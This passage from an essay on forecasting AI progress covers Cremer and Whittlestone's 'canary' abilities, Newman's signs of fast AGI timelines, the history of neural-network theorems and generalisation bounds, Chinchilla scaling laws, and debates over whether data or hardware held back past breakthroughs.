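Finally, they look for canaries. An ability counts as one if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, meaning the only way to reach something important.

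Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 of whom worked in machine learning or computer science. The others included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and a specialist in animal cognition. One opening question was what deep learning would never be able to do. The answers produced a list of 34 abilities, including grammar, common sense and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows without the experts and found three canaries.

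One was forming representations that allow *variable binding*, which means attaching a particular value to a placeholder, such as x in algebra. Another was *flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge, find it again and use it in new situations. The last was *positing unobservables*, which means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as the number of objects or a person's intentions.

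A small part of the graph, with six abilities and five arrows, is enough to show how to find a canary:

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding | Mathematical reasoning | Algebra and proofs use placeholders |
| Variable binding | Flexible memory | A memory needs compact, abstract descriptions to store |
| Flexible memory | Reinterpretation | Revising old knowledge means retrieving and changing it |
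| Flexible memory | Continual learning | New data have to modify what the system already stored |
| Flexible memory | Coping with brittle environments | When rewards come late, a planner must remember its earlier actions |

Three arrows lead out of flexible memory, two lead out of variable binding, and none lead out of the other four abilities. Flexible memory is a canary by this count because it has the most outgoing arrows. Variable binding is a bottleneck because following the arrows from it leads to all five other abilities. In the full graph, variable binding also leads directly to grammar and concept formation.

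The result is sensitive to small changes. If continual learning did not need flexible memory, the two leading abilities would tie at two arrows each. The count also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. In the full graph, flexible memory has separate arrows to "continual learning" and "learning from dynamic data", although the same reason supports both. A 2020 workshop version, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, started from the same 34 abilities but found only two canaries. The 2021 version added positing unobservables.

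### What happened to the three canaries

The evidence is best for variable binding. A conventional computer does this by storing each value at an address and using the variable to find it. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) explains that critics have argued that neural networks would struggle with the kind of processing this makes possible. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism for variable binding that nobody had built into Llama3-70B, an ordinary language model. When the model has to continue an A-B-A pattern with unfamiliar words, components in its early layers convert the words into abstract variables according to how they relate to each other. Components in the middle layers predict the next variable, and later ones look up the word that belongs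 to it.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports a related result for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Across 1,000 random programs, the model represented each of 26 variables in its own compact region, whatever the surrounding code. This evidence is weaker because the researchers first selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted which variable was which, and that selection makes tight clusters more likely.

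Nobody knows exactly when AI achieved variable binding. Yang's team published its findings in February 2025, but Meta had released the model it studied in April 2024, and earlier models may have contained the same mechanism. The date can be unclear even for a single model. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained networks from scratch on a task with abstract sequences. Networks that saw few rules and a small vocabulary first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. A forecaster who watched their test scores could have declared the milestone reached too early.

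AI systems have only partly acquired flexible memory, and researchers disagree about what would count as having it. The debate over new paradigms centered on one form of it, learning on the job. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods, including rewriting a model's prompt and training it further, and concluded that continual learning "is not a single capability". For example, reinforcement learning adapted best when facts changed, while compressing earlier text made models more efficient but hardly better at learning new tasks.

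Developers can also give a model an external memory without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much this helps an agent built on Mistral Large. The agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without a memory, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with instruction. The best models reach about 25% on the same benchmark, so the memory did not make up for a weaker model. But the agent retained only 65% of the solutions it gained from instruction, compared with 88% of those from experience.

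*TFGN* (2026) presents a new training method and describes continual learning as unsolved for large models under realistic conditions, where developers cannot keep the old training data or label each new task. But the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes learning as now spread across weights, external memory and stored skills, and discusses whether the hand-tuned engineering that manages them already counts as a learning mechanism. If it does, AI has had flexible memory for some time; otherwise, that ability may still be years away.

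Whether AI can posit unobservables also depends on how the ability is defined, and largely on the setting. Cremer and Whittlestone had visual scenes in mind, but language models learned to write about numbers and intentions from text, where people had already named those concepts. Inferring a hidden cause that nobody has named is harder. *BabyTheorist* (2026) tests something close to this by showing a model a situation before and after a change. The model has to infer the hidden rule and apply it to a new case. Existing methods still fail, and the paper suggests further research based on how they fail.

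The order of events partly fits the graph. In the graph, mathematical reasoning depends on variable binding but not on flexible memory. Consistent with this, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, which Mowshowitz reported on thezvi, came while continual learning was still an open problem. Analogical reasoning fits less well. The full graph places it after flexible memory, but Yang's team found abstract rule-following, a closely related ability, in a model whose weights do not change after training.

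Long tasks are harder to reconcile with the graph. In it, flexible memory is a condition for planning over long delays, yet by 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that take a person twelve hours. One defence is that METR's tasks are too tidy to count as brittle environments. The 80,000 Hours essay *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) reports that models still struggle with complex real-world work, and describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Another defence is that an agent's notes and long transcripts are a kind of flexible memory, but with definitions this loose, almost any order of events could fit the graph.

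The canaries clearly pass one of the five tests of an indicator, since their authors published them before anyone knew the outcome. They also deserve some credit for foresight. The 2020 list included continual learning, and Steve Newman, a software developer who writes about AI, first heard OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mention that gap at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. But the canaries fail the test of having a date, and other indicators may fail it for the same reason. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman wonders whether AGI will come from recognisable insights or from a long grind whose key insights nobody can identify even afterwards.

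### Abilities without separate breakthroughs

A larger model with more training data may acquire several of the abilities in a graph of this kind at once, with no separate breakthrough for each, even though the graph shows them as a sequence for researchers to achieve one after another. The history of variable binding supports this, since the mechanisms studied in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* did not depend on special features of the network's design.

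The objection can be shown in the example graph by adding "more compute and data" as a seventh node, with an arrow to every ability that scaling improves. That node could easily have more outgoing arrows than flexible memory. Compute, which most timeline forecasts already track, would then become the method's canary. Abilities with a common cause may also arrive together, in which case one gives little warning of the next.

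The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes neurons that models use for many languages and that seem to support abstract thought. These neurons became more important from one generation of models to the next, but their importance did not simply follow the number of parameters, so better data or training methods probably mattered as well as size.

Developers can also work around a missing ability by training the model separately in each skill that the ability would provide. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel points out that this work would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job as people do. AI can therefore gain many of the skills beyond a canary while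 still lacking the canary itself.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged much of this uncertainty. They called their graph "far from definitive" and expected later research to split poorly understood abilities into smaller ones, which could change the arrows and the canaries. They thought such maps would be least reliable for abstract events, and human-level AI is very abstract. Their method also assumes a delay between a canary and the abilities that follow, but the graph doesn't show how long the delay would be, and they accepted that it might be short. They also worried that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

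They still preferred an imperfect map to the unstructured guesses of individual scholars. Because missing a real warning could be worse than watching a false one, they suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary. A low threshold makes sense for a government deciding what to monitor, but it is less useful for a timeline forecast, where a false canary moves the predicted date.

### Lists that other forecasters made

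In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts which questions the field should study. They used the Delphi technique, in which participants answer separately, comment on a summary of all the answers and then score them. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 took part and 12 gave scores.

The experts scored the question "what are the most useful indicators?" 4.10 out of 5 for importance and 3.89 for feasibility, both above average, but the study did not answer it. The question's examples were compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance, and none was a new theory or method. The canary method depends on the choice between measuring tasks and measuring abilities, but the experts scored that question only 3.22 for importance and 2.38 for feasibility. They gave their highest importance score, 4.62, to how to validate forecasts. Only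 7 to 11 people scored each question, so small differences mean little.

In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, also published as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman (2025) described a slow and a fast scenario and listed early differences between them that forecasters could check. AGI here means AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI improves mainly on self-contained problems with clear answers, so it has no earth-shaking effect by 2035. In the fast scenario, AGI could arrive around the end of 2028. Newman reasoned that the two years from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o3 had brought one major breakthrough and that AGI needed several more, so reaching it would take at least twice as long.

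Newman's signs of the fast scenario include:

- reasoning that improves outside mathematics, science and programming
- agents that work for hours in open environments and resist attempts to trick them
- adoption by people who are not enthusiasts
- larger models that are still clearly better
- spending on data centres that keeps growing geometrically
- at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably in continual learning or in using outside knowledge.

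Newman expected that if AGI was only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. This deadline makes the list much easier to test than the canaries. By December 2026, mathematics and long software tasks have advanced far beyond the slow scenario, while messy work and continual learning remain weak. Newman considered the speed-up of AI research the most important sign but doubted that outsiders could see it. METR's estimate for Anthropic has since given them at least a partial view.

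The breakthrough condition worked less well as an indicator. Newman measured breakthroughs against the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, and Alexander's list of May 2026 contains no later advance of that size. If the list is right, AI improved rapidly for well over a year without the annual breakthrough that the fast scenario seemed to require.

Some forecasters rely on measured quantities instead. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) bases its forecast partly on how much AI speeds up programming, and estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, suggests combining the two approaches by having forecasters predict a date for each missing ability, such as continual learning, as well as a single date for AGI. This would supply the dates that the canary graph lacks, but the forecasters would first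 have to agree on a test for each ability.

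## Theorems and scaling laws in the history of neural networks

Lists of missing abilities are hard to use as indicators because people disagree about what counts as having an ability. A theorem about a type of AI system avoids this problem because it states exactly what the system can or cannot do under given conditions. (This section covers theorems about AI systems, not the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026.) The main theorems about neural networks were nevertheless poor guides to which networks would succeed, and forecasters got more use from a scaling curve that nobody could derive from theory.

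### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify images. Its output unit multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights.

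The best-known example is "exclusive or" (XOR), a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, a perceptron has to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must exceed θ. The last condition requires the opposite, so no weights work, however long the perceptron trains. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* explains that no straight line on a graph of the four input pairs separates the two kinds of answer.

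A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results for large images. Rosenblatt's perceptron had fixed detectors between the image and the output unit, each connected to some of the image's points. For a perceptron to decide whether the number of black points is odd, at least one detector must be connected to every point. For it to decide whether a figure is in one piece, some detector must be connected to a number of points that grows without limit as the image gets larger. A perceptron therefore cannot solve these problems by combining many small, local observations.

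### Whether the book stopped neural network research

In the popular account, which IISc Connect repeats, the book triggered the first "AI winter", a long period of reduced interest and funding. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with many of the participants and dates the crisis to the mid-1960s, before the book appeared. By then the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) backed the rival approach, *symbolic AI*, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The leading symbolic AI groups also controlled most of the available computers. Digital computers were improving quickly, while the partly analogue machines of the neural network groups were falling behind. On this account, the book was the last of several contributors to the decline.

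The theorems covered only single-layer networks, and Minsky and Papert had only an intuitive judgement that more layers would not help, so the theorems did not justify rejecting neural networks in general. H. D. Block, a member of Rosenblatt's group, replied in 1970 that the abilities of multilayer networks were still mostly unexplored, but many readers took the book as a verdict on the whole approach. Minsky said in 1981 that the book had ended a literature of several thousand papers. In 1988, Papert complained that the field had misused the book, more than half of which reported things perceptrons could do. Olazaran points out that by then neural networks had returned and both authors had reason to play down their part in the rejection. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert compares the standard history to a fairy tale.

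Olazaran attributes the "official" reading of the book to the rise of symbolic AI. This explanation partly reflects the principle, from the sociology of science, that technical merit alone never settles a controversy. That principle makes it easy to underrate the practical obstacle Rosenblatt's supporters faced in 1970. They had no reliable way to train a network with several layers, and funders had little reason to expect one soon.

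The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that AI as a whole grew steadily in the 1970s. Membership of the field's main professional group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Haigh's lecture slides. These figures are compatible with a decline in neural network research, since most of the growth could have been in symbolic AI. Some neural network research continued, mainly on models of memory and the brain. *Perceptrons* therefore did not start the decline or end the research, although Minsky's own testimony suggests that it discouraged newcomers.

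### The universal approximation theorem

By the late 1980s, researchers could train networks with hidden layers using backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. In 1989 the mathematician George Cybenko proved that such networks have no limitation like the one in *Perceptrons*. For any continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any permitted error ε above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer

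g(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

whose output is within ε of f(x) for every input x. Here σ is an S-shaped curve, each term of the sum is one hidden unit, and aᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ are adjustable weights.

The theorem does not limit how many hidden units a network may need. A simple way to approximate a function is to add up small bumps, each covering a small part of the possible inputs. With ten bumps along each input, a function of two inputs needs 100 bumps, and a function of a 28-by-28-pixel image needs 10^784, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical networks need vastly fewer units because real images are highly structured, but the theorem covers all continuous functions, including those without such structure.

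Cybenko's proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how researchers in the following years had to adjust their networks by hand and restart training many times. Backpropagation did not guarantee the best solution, and by the early 2000s many researchers had moved to methods that were easier to train, such as support vector machines.

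No one could have used the theorem to predict which networks would train well, because it applies equally to good and bad ones. A designer could even have wrongly concluded from it that depth was unnecessary, since one hidden layer is enough in principle. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had eight layers and 60 million weights.

### Why large networks should have failed

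A model *generalises* if it performs well on examples that were not in its training data. Statistical learning theory, which spread after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Vapnik moved to Bell Labs in 1990, links generalisation to a model's capacity. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, h, the largest number of examples that a model can label in every possible way using two labels. For a straight line in a plane, h is 3, because a line can split three well-placed points in all eight ways, but any four points have at least one labelling that a line cannot produce. For the corners of a square, XOR is such a labelling.

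With n training examples, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n]

For a straight line and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.06 at 95% confidence, so test error exceeds training error by at most about six percentage points. If h and n are both 50,000, the last term is 1.3, and the bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

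The bound sets only an upper limit on error, so it never implied that a large network would fail, but it gave no reason to expect success either. Vapnik treated simplicity and fit to the data as a trade-off. The theorist Rishi Sonthali told Koch and Peterson that classical statisticians looked for exactly the right level of complexity, whereas modern networks could be made bigger without anything bad happening.

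In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how little these bounds explained. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one. A standard network with about 1.6 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, but classified only about 10% of new images correctly, no better than chance. When trained on the correct labels, the same network again learned the whole training set, but classified about 86% of new images correctly, even without the usual techniques for preventing memorisation.

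Any bound that depends only on the network's capacity, the number of examples and the training error must be the same in both experiments, because all three are the same. The bound must be at least 90%, the error with random labels, so it cannot explain the 14% error with correct ones. An adequate explanation has to take account of the data or the training process.

Zhang's experiment came five years after AlexNet, so practice was well ahead of theory. Theorists have since studied *double descent*, in which a model's test error first falls as the model grows, then rises around the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then falls again. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that training is widely believed to favour simple functions, but that theorists have described this preference precisely only in special cases.

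### How benchmarks took the place of theory

Researchers could keep building networks that theory did not explain because the field had adopted another way to judge them. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from academia, industry and government, trace the change to early AI researchers' failure to settle their disputes. For decades ARPA had given a few leading scientists large grants with few conditions. Those scientists disagreed about whether a good theory should resemble the brain, resemble the mind or follow formal logic. Without agreed tests, they often promoted their work with small demonstrations that did not extend to harder problems.

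Commercial hopes for AI collapsed in the 1980s, and funders wanted measurable results. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed competitions in which each team's program would receive a single accuracy score on unseen data. The winner would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in speech recognition, took place in 1987. A statistical model from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The BBN model won decisively the next year against a larger field. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and the scores settled the argument after theoretical debate had failed to do so.

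The new system had clear advantages. People could contribute without first choosing a theory of intelligence, funders could see what they were paying for, and a sudden jump in the best score pointed to an important new method. AlexNet benefited from this system because it beat every rival in the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989, so a reviewer looking for theoretical novelty would have had little reason to notice it.

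The drawback was a narrower idea of what made a method good. Earlier papers often included a "learning curve", which plotted accuracy against the number of training examples and so favoured methods that needed little data. Tables of accuracy scores largely replaced these curves. Leading conferences came to expect a record score more than a new theory, and the safest way to achieve one was to slightly improve the current best method. Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on deep learning grew explosively from 2013 while output on other methods stagnated. They call the result a monoculture that gave up explainability and efficiency for accuracy.

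Researchers disagreed about how much it mattered that deep learning worked without a theory to explain it. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that refusing to use a successful method because it lacks a theory is like searching for lost keys only under the street light.

Koch and Peterson's history makes a good case that benchmarks changed what researchers valued. It is less conclusive about how much benchmarks caused the monoculture, because graphics processors and large datasets arrived in the same period and helped neural networks far more than competing methods. The publication counts also cannot show whether the neglected methods would have caught up if researchers had given them more attention.

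### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to predict how well a language model would perform before it was trained, whereas benchmark scores describe existing models. They measured *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next *token* (a word or part of one). Loss followed a *power law*, meaning each tenfold increase in model size, data or compute cut it by a constant percentage, provided nothing else limited the model's performance.

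Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a revised law in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

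For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times as much compute could choose between these plans:

| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| Ten times the compute, all spent on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 |
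| Ten times the compute, size and data raised equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 |

The balanced plan reduces the loss by about 1.5 times as much as the other plan. It also uses less compute than the plan from Kaplan's team, which advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Many later language models followed the Chinchilla law, as *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

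Forecasters found this formula more useful than any of the theorems because they can project its inputs, such as budgets, chip prices and the supply of text. They can also test its numerical prediction against the next large model. A developer can fit the curve to small, cheap models before paying for a large one. Cybenko's theorem, by comparison, guarantees that a good network exists but does not show how to find it or what it would cost.

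An empirical law can still be wrong, and Hoffmann's team corrected Kaplan's law within two years. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated the Chinchilla formula from the original data and got a higher floor, E = 1.82, and a β of 0.37. For the models in the example, the predicted losses change by less than 0.06. But the expected reduction in loss from ten times the compute, divided equally between model size and data, falls from 0.07 to 0.05. Small errors in the fit therefore matter most when someone uses the curve to decide whether further scaling is worthwhile.

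According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The report stresses that this is an observed regularity, which may break down at larger scales. Scaling laws predict technical measures, but not which tasks a model can do or what customers will pay for. The report gives the example of GPT-4.5, which improved as predicted but which OpenAI discontinued.

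By 2026, Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws described a smaller share of progress, because most of OpenAI's gains since GPT-4 had come from later stages of training, which those laws do not cover.

### Theories that made correct predictions

Theorists still cannot fully explain why loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most based on the structure of the data, but find that no theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings. Theorists have had more success with the training process, where they have explained some observations and predicted others.

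One success concerns the *learning rate*, η, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. On a simple loss curve, ½sx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If the curvature s is above 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time and training diverges. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the curvature of real networks rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it, without training diverging. Theorists explained this observation a year later by showing that overshooting pushes a network towards flatter regions. By 2025 Cohen's team could closely predict the course of training for several methods.

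Theory came before practice in the choice of learning rate for large models. The best rate usually changes as a network gets wider, with more units in each layer, and searching for it on a very large model takes a lot of computing. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied networks of infinite width and found that, under every stable way of adjusting the training settings, the network's internal features either stay frozen or continue to change as it learns. The rule that keeps them changing, known as μP, implies that the best learning rate should stay nearly constant as the network grows. Yang's team confirmed this in 2022 by training transformers of different widths, and developers can now tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. The mathematics applies only to extremely wide networks, so Simon and colleagues caution that it does not fully explain why the method works so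 well at practical sizes.

More recently, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used two properties of text to predict how quickly loss should fall with more data. The first is how fast the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They found that it falls roughly as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.) With P training tokens, random noise in the measured connections is about P^(−1/2). A model can only learn connections stronger than the noise, so the longest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)).

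The second property is how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

loss above the minimum ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. Ten times as much data should let a model use context 3.7 times as long and cut the excess loss by 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so the same increase in data should cut the excess loss by 28%.

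Cagnetta and colleagues then trained language models on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their margins of error over most of the range tested. This is stronger evidence than fitting a curve, because the researchers did not adjust the formula to match the measured slope. But the test was not completely independent, because they estimated γ from the predictions of trained models, though other types of model gave similar values. They also published the prediction and the test together, so nobody outside the team could see the prediction in advance.

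The experiments covered connections spanning only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. The theory also assumes that data is the only constraint, but developers have to balance data against model size and compute. If the theory holds at the scale of leading models, a forecaster could estimate the benefit of more text from the text's statistics and one well-trained model, without a series of training runs.

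## The delay between an algorithm and its success

Scaling laws describe what a developer gains by adding data and compute to an existing method. Many well-known successes in AI came about in roughly this way, years or decades after researchers published the main algorithm. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of data usually caused the delay.

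### Six breakthroughs and their ingredients

Wissner-Gross reviewed six widely publicised advances and recorded how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were, in years, when each one succeeded.

| Success | Main algorithm | Age | Main dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, which infers the likeliest words from sounds | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
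| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching through possible moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster chess games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson, *Jeopardy!* champion, 2011 | Mixture of experts, which combines specialised models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
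| GoogLeNet, object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, a design suited to images | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 video games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

A breakthrough that needs several ingredients cannot happen until all of them exist. In all six cases the dataset was newer than the algorithm, so Wissner-Gross inferred that data might have been the limiting factor. On this view, useful algorithms go unnoticed in the literature until someone builds a dataset good enough to demonstrate their value, and prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

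All six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992, so the delay mostly grows with the date of the success, from 10 years in 1994 to 23 in 2015. The average of 18 years is therefore a poor guide to how long an algorithm normally takes to become useful, and later successes with the same algorithms would raise it.

Wissner-Gross also dated algorithms and datasets differently. He counted an algorithm's age from its original version, although most of the systems used a variant of the one in the table. He counted the age of Watson's documents from their last update, although Wikipedia opened in 2001. Counting from 2001 would make that dataset ten years old, and counting from GoogLeNet's own design would make its algorithm brand new. With these two changes, the averages become 14 years for algorithms and 4.2 for datasets, which is still a large gap.

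Wissner-Gross's speech entry, which dates human-level recognition of spontaneous speech to 1994, is probably wrong. In *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance*, van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken (1995) compared three recognition systems with thirty listeners on eighty sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* recordings. Native listeners got 2.6% of the words wrong and the machines 12.6%. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clearly recorded speech read aloud.

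Microsoft researchers reported parity with professional transcribers in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), which *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) identifies as the first such claim for conversation. The transcribers made errors on 5.9% of words in one set of telephone calls and 11.3% in another, compared with 5.8% and 11% for Microsoft's system. Researchers had the *Wall Street Journal* recordings for 25 years before a machine matched people at transcribing conversation, so the speech entry becomes a counterexample instead of a success. Removing it hardly changes the averages.

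Wissner-Gross also chose only six cases, all of them successes. The list leaves out datasets from the same decades that no breakthrough followed. Even if every breakthrough comes soon after a new dataset, most new datasets may not lead to a breakthrough.

### Progress without new data

Two of the six cases allow a closer test, because an earlier system had used the same data. In one of them, IBM's engineers first used the database of grandmaster games in 1991, in a predecessor of Deep Blue (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*), so the version of Deep Blue that lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 already had it. The version that won in May 1997 had 480 chess chips instead of 216 and examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, twice as many as before.

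More hardware was only part of the explanation for Deep Blue's success. After the 1996 defeat, the engineers judged its searching ability acceptable and spent most of their time on its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. They increased the number of chess features it recognised from about 6,400 to over 8,000 and set most of the weights by hand. The game database could add a bonus of at most half a pawn to a move that grandmasters had favoured. Campbell and colleagues call the search and the evaluation function critical, and list the database among the factors that "also played a role".

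The other case is GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest. It had one-twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and was much more accurate. The leading entries used no new sources of data. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) credited most of the recent progress in image recognition to new ideas and better network designs. They had an interest in saying so, but data cannot explain why one system is more accurate than another trained on the same images.

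In the other cases data and compute are hard to separate. Och (2005), in *The machines do the translating*, described Google's translation system as learning from documents paired with their translations. MIT Technology Review's *Repetez en anglais, s’il vous plait* reports a researcher's suggestion that Google may have had an advantage over its rivals because it had a huge number of computers and the whole internet to draw on. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games, and the program produced its own data by playing them, so a developer with more compute could also generate more data.

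### The case for hardware

Wissner-Gross's table has no column for hardware. Adding one would not help much, because computers improve every year and the machine used for a breakthrough is nearly always new. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows about 4,000-fold in 18 years. An old algorithm may have succeeded when it did because someone could finally afford to run it.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made this argument long before. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power of the brain from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye:

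1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

Moravec argued that AI started slowly because its computers had barely improved. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers moved from a few multimillion-dollar machines to many cheap ones, but each program still ran at about one million instructions a second. The speed then doubled every year and reached 500 million by 1998. Over the same years, machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. Wissner-Gross's table fits these dates, since all six of its algorithms appeared shortly before or soon after computers began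 to improve.

Chess is a useful comparison because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the thirty-year stall. Chess programs improved steadily, from beginner level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this improvement to a handful of good ideas, a store of past games and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. Chess suits computers unusually well, so its progress does not prove that faster machines would have helped the rest of AI as much.

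Moravec's forecasts changed several times. In the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls disagreeing and estimating in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a sufficiently powerful machine in about ten years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he put the brain's speed at 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. Later writers often shortened this to a prediction of human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 Moravec predicted a robot with human intellectual ability in 2040.

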